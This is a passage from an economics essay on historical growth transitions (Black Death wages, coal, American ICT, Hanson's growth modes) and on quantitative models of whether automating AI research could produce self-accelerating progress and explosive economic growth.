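W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how much wages fall when more people share the land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α using the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population in 1348 for reasons unrelated to the economy. They compared wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s and got an α of 0.70. At that value, a 32% fall in population raises wages by about 31% with no change in productivity.

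Given α, we can infer changes in productivity from changes in wages and population. England had almost the same wages and population in the 1630s as in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of workers would have earned more. After the 1630s, population and wages rose together, which could happen only if productivity was rising.

Bouscasse and colleagues then built a fuller model that includes capital, plagues and the effect of income on population growth. They used ten-year averages of building workers' wages, population and returns on property. They estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth most likely began in 1600, but the date is uncertain. In the simple version of the model, there is a 59% chance that it began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680.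 They fixed the later change at 1810 in advance, so their model isn't independent evidence for that date.

Growth of 5% a decade is much slower than Britain's actual growth in the 19th century. In the model, much of the difference comes from a fall in the importance of land. Before 1760, 1% more land would have raised output by about 0.54%, but by 1860 it would have added only 0.29%. When the economists kept land's importance constant, they needed productivity growth of 16% a decade after 1800 to explain the same wages.

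If workers and capital both double on the same land, output rises by 38% in the earlier economy, where land's importance is 0.54, and by 64% in the later one, where it is 0.29. Output per person falls by 31% in the earlier economy and by 18% in the later one. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, so depending less on land mattered greatly. It also allowed better technology to raise wages more. In a version of the model that accounts for changes in working days, productivity growth of 6% a decade eventually raises wages fourfold under pre-industrial conditions, but 18-fold under the conditions of 1860.

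Bouscasse and colleagues infer, mainly from rents, that production came to need less land after 1760. Labour and capital grew enormously, which should have made land scarce and driven up its rent, but rents rose only modestly. They attribute the reduced need for land mostly to coal-fired steam power, which replaced energy sources that required fields and forests. Energy use in England and Wales rose almost 11-fold between 1700 and 1850, and nearly all of the increase came from coal.

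Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke compared the growth of European cities near coalfields and far from them. They concluded that access to coal explained a large part of city growth, but only after 1750. To check that people hadn't just looked for coal near growing cities, they also used the location of the ancient rocks in which coal forms. Their result suggests that coal became much more valuable once people had the technology to use it.

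Bouscasse and colleagues' emphasis on steam seems hard to reconcile with Crafts' tiny estimates of its contribution before 1830. This may partly be because coal replaced land even without steam engines. Coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and almost 80% in 1800, when there were still few steam engines. Burning coal for heat saved wood, and therefore the land needed to grow it. Crafts' type of growth accounting can also understate the value of removing a bottleneck, because it measures only what steam power earned and saved.

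On this reading, escaping a fixed input mattered more than the growth of any one industry. Coal use grew by about 2% a year from 1700 to 1850, far more slowly than cotton in its best decades, but it eased a limit on the whole economy. The nearest equivalent today would be no longer needing human labour, including the labour used to produce AI.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this reading. Rents would also have stayed low if Britain was importing more food and materials grown on other countries' land, as it was with raw cotton. Bouscasse and colleagues also acknowledge that whether the change counts as a fall in land's importance or a rise in productivity depends on how detailed the economic model is. New technology caused much of the change under either description.

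Other explanations start from institutions, wages or culture. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made property secure by limiting the king's power, which laid the foundation for growth. Bouscasse and colleagues think growth began too early for this. In their simple model, productivity rose by 34% between 1600 and 1680, and productivity growth did not jump after 1688. But they can't rule out a later start, and secure property may have helped keep growth going.

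Robert Allen, an economic historian, argued that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so inventors had more to gain in Britain than elsewhere from machines that saved labour and burned coal. His theory explains why technology moved away from land, so it is partly compatible with the land reading. The historians Joel Mokyr and Deirdre McCloskey instead emphasise a new belief that science and reason could improve life. The spread of printing and literacy before 1600 fits their explanation, but the explanation doesn't predict a precise date, so the new estimates can't test it well. None of these theories gives a single industry the main role.

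### American information technology from 1995 to 2004

Information and communications technology (ICT) comes closer than cotton or steam to showing that one small sector can raise national growth. The industries that made computers, software and telecoms equipment produced 1.4% of American business output in 1974–90 and 2.5% in 1996–2001. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, separately estimated the gains from making these products and the gains to businesses that used more of them. The table gives their results, as Crafts reports them, in percentage points of annual labour productivity growth.

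| Source of growth | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of more ICT equipment per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Higher productivity in making ICT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Use of more of other equipment and buildings | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Higher productivity in everything else | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Productivity growth rose by 0.89 percentage points between the early and late 1990s. Greater use of ICT contributed 0.56 points and better production of ICT contributed 0.36, together slightly more than the whole increase. Dividing the contributions by the sector's weights implies that, in the later period, productivity in making ICT grew by about 31% a year and ICT equipment per worker grew by about 16% a year.

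These figures don't show how much slower growth would have been without ICT, because businesses might have bought other equipment instead. Crafts notes that estimating the difference would require a much more complex model. The calculation also leaves out any gains that ICT users made without paying for them, such as better ways of organising work.

Dale Jorgenson, an economist at Harvard, also thought ICT played a large part in the acceleration. He traced its timing to semiconductor prices, which began to fall faster around 1995 and made computers cheaper for every other industry. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was more sceptical, arguing in 2000 that part of the acceleration was a temporary effect of the business cycle and that efficiency had not improved outside durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers. He accepted that other industries had bought a lot of equipment,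 but saw little sign that it had made them more efficient beyond the direct effect of having more equipment.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about how gains spread. Buying more computers raises growth only while the investment boom lasts. If computers also helped firms keep finding better methods, productivity could continue to rise after investment slowed.

The boom did not last. According to Crafts and Woltjer, ICT added 0.77 points a year to American productivity growth from 1974 to 1995, 1.50 points from 1995 to 2004, and only 0.64 points from 2004 to 2012. After 2004, the contribution from using ICT fell from 0.78 to 0.36 points, and that from making it fell from 0.72 to 0.28. John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made ICT or used it heavily.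 This pattern fits the view that firms made a set of one-time improvements and then returned to ordinary progress.

ICT still added more to annual growth than steam did. Even before 1995, it contributed twice steam's peak of 0.38 percentage points. Differences in measurement explain only part of the gap. Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, while Crafts measured steam engines by their horsepower. He estimates that the quality adjustment adds slightly under 0.1 points to the contribution from using ICT and about the same to the contribution from making it.

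From 1974 to 2012, the industries that produced ICT accounted for about 54% of the American productivity growth that didn't come from extra equipment. A very small sector can therefore be the largest source of this growth for decades. But these industries raised growth by about one percentage point for nine years, which was far from explosive and not a growth transition.

### Hanson's growth modes

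Cotton, railways and computers all belong to the industrial economy, so perhaps a larger change would be a better guide to a new growth transition. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the last two million years of world output into three "growth modes", which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Output in each mode grows at a roughly steady rate until a faster mode takes over. Each mode increased world output by a factor of a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

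In the simplest version of his model, world output is the sum of the modes' outputs, so a new mode can start as a tiny part of the total and grow to make up most of it, like the sector that doubled every year in the earlier example. A sector's small size today is therefore weak evidence against a coming transition.

Hanson also tried a version in which growth modes can be substitutes or complements. His estimates suggest that farming substituted for hunting, and that the Industrial Revolution was a smoother transition because industry complemented farming. If a new mode also needed the old one's output, it would take over more gradually than in the simple sum.

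Hanson concluded that a new growth mode could appear within the next century. He calculated that if it resembled the earlier ones, the world economy might double every two weeks or less. He also considered a much slower mode, in which the economy would double every two years. If that mode lasted for 20 doublings, more than any mode so far, it would end after 40 years.

The extrapolation rests on only two transitions between three modes, which is too few to show whether future increases in speed will follow a pattern or how much they are likely to vary. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds no very strong reasons to expect the modes to follow any particular pattern, but considers Hanson's projection reasonable as a best guess. The data are also weak. According to an earlier version of Hanson's paper, the oldest figures for world output come from estimates of prehistoric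 population.

Different models can also fit the same broad history. Cold Takes prefers a model in which growth accelerates gradually, because more people have more ideas, which raise output and so support more people. That model also points to dramatic growth this century. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, and that the yearly amount increased only around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In Philippon's model, living standards keep rising by larger amounts, but the model gives no reason to expect each new period to be a hundred times faster than the last.

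Hanson's list also includes only the changes that led to a new growth mode. It leaves out cotton, railways and computers, which all grew much faster than the economies around them while they were small, but none of which became a new mode by itself.

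## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

AI research is the clearest candidate for a self-improving sector, because a better AI system can do some of the work of building the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that a laboratory could hand all of its research over to AI and still see progress slow down, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last or the machines could run short of something they can't supply. They therefore ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed constant. If it did, the acceleration would be self-sustaining.

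### The research equation

Growth economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ

Here A is the level of technology, g_A is its growth rate and L is the number of researchers. In AI, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency. If new methods reach the same performance with a tenth of the computing power, A has risen tenfold.

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 52% if λ is 0.6, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve only half the growth rate once A has doubled.

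With a constant number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. It stays steady only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, which gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_L

where g_L is the growth rate of the number of researchers.

Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that needs half as much computing lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so their number is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives

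g_A ∝ A^(−β) × A^λ = A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates only if the returns to research (λ/β) exceed 1. Each doubling of A then speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty slows it down. The table shows what happens at different values of λ/β when λ is 0.6.

| λ/β | Growth rate after A doubles | Time the next doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 56% lower | 2.3 times as long |
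| 1 | unchanged | the same |
| 1.2 | 7% higher | 7% shorter |
| 5 | 39% higher | 28% shorter |

If every doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings within about 15 times the length of the first. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Real chips can do only a limited amount of useful work, so the equation can at best describe what happens before progress approaches that limit.

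Automating research could also cause a one-time jump in research effort. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the world's stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is about the number of human researchers in all fields. This would speed up progress at first whatever the value of λ/β, but if λ/β is below 1, the extra speed would fade as ideas get harder to find.

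### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists usually estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of research effort, as the steady-growth formula suggests. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found a value of about 1/3 for the whole economy. Productivity growth has been roughly constant for a century while the number of researchers has increased greatly, so each further improvement has taken more researchers.

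At that value, automating all research would not sustain even steady growth if the population stayed constant. With a growing population, Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

Headcounts may overstate how much research effort has grown, because average ability probably falls as more people become researchers. The economists Ekerdt and Wu adjust for this and estimate that λ/β is about 3/5. An AI developer would avoid the decline in average ability by running more copies of its best model.

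The estimate of λ/β for semiconductors is much higher, at about 5, because chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months while the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast. This estimate attributes all of the progress to the industry's own researchers, so the true value is lower if they also benefited from spillovers, such as better optics or materials developed elsewhere.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected measurements of how quickly AI algorithms have become more efficient. The computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, halving every 16 months. For language models, it halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved faster, about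 every 3.6 months, but part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of about 6 months for language models.

They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of AI researchers, which puts λ/β above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their range as 1 to 4 and compares it with other published estimates.

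| Type of software | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The estimates may also be too high for the same reason as the semiconductor figure. A laboratory can use ideas from universities, competitors and free software without employing the people who had them.

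The growth of computing power is a more serious omission. Human researchers have had more and more computing power for experiments, and an estimate that counts only people overstates their contribution, because the extra experiments made some of the discoveries possible. According to an automatic summary of Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, dividing growth in efficiency by growth in laboratory staff gives a λ/β of about 1.3, but the effective return falls about threefold, to well below 1, if computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and stays fixed while AI researchers multiply.

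Past returns may also be a poor guide to automated research. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ could be higher for AI, because a large AI system can share information internally much faster than people can talk to each other. AI might also combine more existing ideas at once than a human brain can, which would lower β. But if researchers must wait for one experiment's result before designing the next, there could be a maximum growth rate that adding researchers cannot raise.

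### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition, which doesn't assume that the number of effective researchers is proportional to A. They express it using elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

In their basic model, existing knowledge affects new discoveries through two feedback loops. In the first, a higher A directly makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements. The economists multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the two strengths. Progress accelerates if the sum is greater than 1.

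Suppose a 1% rise in A directly raises the number of improvements found each year by 0.4%. It also raises AI capabilities by 2%, and each 1% rise in capabilities adds 0.2% to the improvements found. This second effect adds another 2 × 0.2 = 0.4%, for a total of 0.8%. When A doubles, researchers find 74% more improvements a year. Keeping A growing at the same percentage rate would take 100% more, so its growth rate falls by 13%.

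If AI becomes more useful in research, so that each 1% rise in capabilities adds 0.4% to the improvements found, the second loop's strength rises to 0.8 and the total to 1.2. When A doubles, researchers then find 130% more improvements a year, and the growth rate rises by 15%.

The earlier condition is a special case. In the research equation, the direct loop has strength 1 − β and the loop through AI researchers has strength λ, so the two strengths add up to more than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

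The elasticities can change over time, so an acceleration may not last. If the programs that run calculations on chips already reach 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. If AI speeds up one part of training but not another, the second part eventually takes up nearly all the computing. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the loop needs only narrow capabilities useful for AI research, which may improve without the broader ones other industries need.

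Fuller models also include financial feedback loops. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so AI progress could accelerate even if the software loops were too weak to accelerate it on their own. The financial loops depend on the supply of chips and take longer than changes in software.

### How close the loop is to the threshold

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three factors: the returns to research, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests of AI models on a single scale.

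They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, laboratory staff and computing power have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate from the relationship between training computation and index scores that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate, those 4.5 points must more than double research effort, which requires an increase of more than about 15% per point in logarithmic terms. One point is the difference between Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

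They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on a fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic technical staff surveyed about a model called Claude Mythos Preview reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

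Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Research also requires inputs other than staff time, so making staff twice as productive doesn't double research effort.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been increasing. If it had risen steadily from zero, it would have reached about 18% by the end, which is above the threshold. Whether progress is accelerating depends on the gain from the latest model, which nobody has measured directly.

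The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table shows how the required gain changes if research inputs still triple every year.

| Annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Required gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
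| 3-fold, the value they use | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the fastest rate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The estimates differ partly because the lower ones cover only the first stage of training, while the highest covers all kinds of algorithmic progress. Research inputs may also have started growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the returns to research are lower and the required gain is higher.

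An experiment by METR suggests that AI agents still run out of ideas quickly. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers cost about $2,500 per 1% improvement, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one unusually well-defined problem, so they are only weak evidence about research in general.

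### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Tadepalli's calibration is closer to the threshold. He objects to the simple research equation because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace any leading AI researcher. In his model, research consists of many complementary tasks, and AI can do only some of them.

If the supply of computing is fixed, AI research can accelerate itself only if AI improves fast enough in two ways. It must do its existing tasks with less computing, so that the same chips supply more research labour. It must also learn new tasks, or the tasks that only people can do will become weak links that limit the pace of research. Learning new tasks isn't enough by itself, because the same computing then has to cover a growing number of tasks.

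Tadepalli measures each condition with a number that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. For the first, he divides growth in efficiency by growth in research staff, which gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For the second, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work it couldn't do before. After removing the part of this progress that came from more computing, he gets a return of 3.45.

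He then drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, and both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because the ranges are his own choices based on noisy historical data. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

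The model also leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new AI models. If either need holds back research, progress may not accelerate even in a draw that meets both conditions.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemiology. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. In the same way, an improvement in AI is amplified if it leads to further improvements larger than itself. His reproduction number is

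R = χa/σ

where a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how fast research gets harder. (This σ is not the elasticity of substitution.) If the research equation holds and every gain gets through, R is simply λ/β. The threshold of 1 is therefore the same as in Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

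Burtsev uses the number, R, to study how an acceleration might begin and end. In one of his examples, R starts at 0.75 because only half of AI's potential contribution reaches the next system. As laboratories become better at using AI, R rises to about 1.06 when AI is a fifth of the way to the limit of what current methods can achieve. By the halfway point, R has fallen back to about 0.75 because research has become harder. The acceleration is temporary, although a new kind of AI method could raise the limit and start another one.

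More money or staff would speed up progress in this model without changing R, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. A weak loop can also shorten the timeline a lot. In a scenario where R stays below 1, AI reaches Burtsev's threshold for superhuman AI after 74 years instead of 96.

The time between generations of AI systems limits how fast AI research can accelerate. If R is 1.2 and an improvement takes half a year to affect research, its effect takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however much laboratories spend.

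Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.2 from each of the other two. The combined number is 1.1, so progress accelerates across the group even though none could sustain acceleration alone. Someone who calibrated the model to one company could miss this. But Burtsev chose his values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them, so his scenarios can't show where AI research stands today.

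### Whether experiments need more computing power

The main objection to a software-driven acceleration is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A million AI researchers might propose a million new training methods, but with a fixed number of chips they could try only a few at large scale.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments, and λ > β is still enough for an acceleration. If it is below 1, the lack of experiments eventually limits progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that an acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could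 then have caused an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing AI models. At that share, Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula implies that unlimited research labour would raise research effort by at most 50% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and they measured how much the companies responded by using more computing per employee. They got an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing and researchers strong substitutes.

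Whitfill and Wu then replaced a company's total computing with the number of near-frontier experiments it could afford, because experiments have to grow along with the models. If a method works only in large models, researchers must test it in large models, and each test costs more than it did a few years ago. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

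The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to decide between them. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption especially weakens the second result, because it holds the number of frontier experiments constant over time, although the estimate should be based on changes in that number.

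Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes researchers at Epoch AI as saying they know of no good estimate of this elasticity. They argue that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy, and that this should count as evidence about AI research too. But an elasticity measured in factories may not apply to a laboratory that can redesign its experiments.

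Eth and Davidson reply to the objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If a training run needs half as much computing, the same chips can do twice as many runs. This holds as long as researchers keep testing models of the same capability. If they use the freed computing to train more capable models, as they have so far, the experiments get larger too. Whitfill and Wu therefore assume that algorithmic progress doesn't increase the number of frontier experiments a company can run.

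AI could still get around the limit by learning more from small experiments. If researchers could predict the behaviour of a large model from one a thousandth of its size, they could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. A fixed advantage of this kind would raise the level of progress without removing the bottleneck. AI would have to keep getting better at such predictions to prevent the bottleneck from returning.

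There is some evidence that small experiments miss important improvements. Gundlach and co-authors, discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would eventually stop helping unless developers also trained their models with more computing. But researchers may have found few methods suited to small models because they expected to have more chips every year. If computing stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for such methods.

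Even if computing power eventually limits AI research, the research could speed up for a while first. How long depends on the elasticity, how much better AI becomes at choosing experiments, and whether companies keep buying chips.

### What AI laboratories report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though humans still supervised the work. Tadepalli describes a catalogue by Anthropic staff that divides the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time spent on it and rates how far AI has automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and publishes only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

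Having Claude lead 26% of the work would raise research output by at most 35%, assuming that all the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, the tasks Claude leads no longer take any staff time, and the staff move to the other 74%. Output would double in this way only if Claude took over half of the work. The actual gain could be smaller, because people still supervise the tasks Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also helps with the others.

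The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added to the company's software per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and choosing the next step well is only part of a research project.

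None of these figures shows that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days from 2023 on, so it grew about one and a half times as fast in the later period. Much of that growth came from more computing power. Tadepalli relies on an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and human researchers made most of that progress.

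The laboratories' figures are better evidence that AI's role in research is growing than that the feedback loop has passed the threshold. The laboratories have a commercial interest in impressive results, and their figures mostly measure activity or staff opinions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Even if that happens, progress will keep accelerating only if each successor speeds up research more than increasing difficulty and any shortage of computing power slow it down.

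## Whether faster AI research would speed up the rest of the economy

Faster AI research would benefit the wider economy only if the improved AI systems did work that people pay for, such as keeping accounts or repairing engines, or helped researchers in other fields find better methods. Whether growth then became explosive would depend on how much of production and research AI could take over.

### The condition for explosive growth

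Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that uses capital in both production and research. With a constant number of people, it follows two equations:

Y ∝ A × K^α

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × K^ξ

Here A is technology across the whole economy, not only in AI software, and g_A is its growth rate. K is capital, which includes the computers that run AI. The exponents α and ξ measure how much extra capital adds to production and research, respectively, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Automating a production task raises α, and automating a research task raises ξ, because capital then performs more of the tasks.

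In the long run capital grows in proportion to output, since people invest part of what they produce. Putting K in place of Y in the first equation gives K ∝ A × K^α, and therefore K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the second equation gives

g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates without limit if the exponent is positive, which means that

ξ/(1−α) > β

The factor 1/(1−α) comes from reinvestment. If α is one third, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% directly. The extra output pays for 1% more capital, which raises output by another third of a per cent, and so on until output and capital are both 1.5% higher. If α is 0.9, the same improvement eventually raises both by 10%.

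Round numbers can illustrate how the two kinds of automation compare. Suppose α starts at one third, β is 3, λ (the exponent on total research effort) is 1, and capital does no research at first. Returns to research (λ/β) are then one third, in line with the estimate for the whole economy.

If AI takes over all research but no production, ξ rises to 1 and α stays at one third. The left side of the condition is then 1/(2/3) = 1.5, but it needs to exceed 3. Each 1% improvement in technology leads to 1.5% more research effort, but keeping technology growing at the same rate would take 3% more, so progress speeds up when AI takes over research and then slows down.

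Now suppose that AI takes over the same fraction f of tasks in research and in production. Then ξ equals f, and α rises from 1/3 to 1/3 + 2f/3. The condition becomes

1.5 × f/(1 − f) > 3

which holds when f is above two thirds. Automating half of the tasks in both gives 1.5, exactly the same as automating all research and no production. Automating 80% of both gives 6, twice what is needed.

The result is sensitive to the returns to research, as the table shows for the same starting α.

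| Returns to research (λ/β) | All research automated, no production | Fraction needed if both are automated equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Growth slows again | 67% |
| 3/5 | Growth slows again, but only just | 53% |
| 1 | Growth explodes | 40% |

Automating research alone is enough if λ/β is above two thirds. Some estimates for AI software are higher than that, but returns would have to be that high for technology across the economy, including farming, building and medicine.

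Automating production alone has a much stronger effect. If capital could do all production, α would be 1, and growth would explode however small a part capital played in research. A fixed resource that earns 5% of income would limit α to 0.95, making the factor 1/(1−α) equal to 20. With β at 3, ξ would then only have to exceed 0.15. If the resource complements machines, its share of income would keep rising, but growth with fully automated research would still accelerate until that share reached about a third.

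### An earlier and milder estimate

AI could also raise growth without doing any research by itself, if it made scientists rely more on computers. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated how large this effect might be. They start from the fact that a country can add computing power much faster than it can add scientists. If research comes to depend more on computing, they argue, investors buy more computing power for each scientist, scientists become more productive, and the resulting growth funds further investment.

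To measure how much deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, depends on computing, they collected data on 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for two image-recognition tasks. They compared each model's performance with the computing it used and the estimated skill of the team that built it. They concluded that a firm doing research with deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering is now. If this kind of research spread widely, US productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as it did on average over the previous 70 years.

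In their model, the long-run growth rate of technology is

g_A = n × (b + c)/(1 − b − θ)

where n is population growth, b and c are the exponents on capital and scientists in research, and θ measures how much existing knowledge helps new research. They illustrate it with θ at 1/2 and c at 2/5. Equipment accounts for about 6% of academic spending on science and engineering research. Raising that share to 30% at those values would multiply the growth rate by 1.9.

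Those values imply that research gets harder fairly slowly. If θ is low enough that the returns to scientists' work match the one third in the earlier illustration, the same shift multiplies growth by only 1.5. Besiroglu and colleagues also assume that b and θ add up to less than 1, which rules out explosive growth. They find a modest transition to faster growth in which people still do the research. This result is based on two image-recognition tasks, which may be a poor guide to fields where progress depends on laboratory work.

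### Why a network of research sectors lowers the threshold

The two-thirds threshold does not distinguish between kinds of technology. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and colleagues separate research on AI software and research on chips from research in general. Each kind of progress increases how much work AI can do. Better software lets the same chips run more AI workers, better chips do more computing for the same money, and a richer economy can buy more chips. The AI workers can then do part of the work in every sector, including research on software and chips.

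A simplified calculation shows how this network lowers the threshold. For each sector, it estimates how many more AI workers the economy could eventually run if AI did all the work in that sector and the number of AI workers rose by 1%.

- In final production, output rises by 1%, which pays for 1% more chips.
- In general research, with returns of one third, technology improves by a third of a per cent. Reinvestment turns this into 0.5% more output and 0.5% more chips.
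- In AI software research, with returns of 1, software becomes 1% more efficient, so the same chips run 1% more AI workers.
- In chip research, with the estimated returns of 5, chips become 5% more efficient.

The four effects add up to 7.5%. If AI does only a fraction f of the tasks in every sector, each effect shrinks in proportion, and growth explodes when 7.5 × f is greater than 1. The threshold is therefore about 13%, which matches the figure Davidson and colleagues report for their full model. With only the first two sectors, the sum is 1.5% and the threshold is two thirds, as in the earlier illustration. The feedback through software and chips accounts for the entire difference between the two thresholds.

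Chips matter most in this calculation, where automating 1% of the tasks in chip research has five times the effect of automating 1% of the tasks in final production. The economists' working paper also gives a ratio of five, but their summary for general readers gives about ten. Chip research also employs far fewer people than production, so 1% of its tasks is much less work.

If spillovers from other fields mean that the true returns to chip research are only 2.5, the threshold rises from 13% to 20%. Without any automation of chip research, the threshold is 40%.

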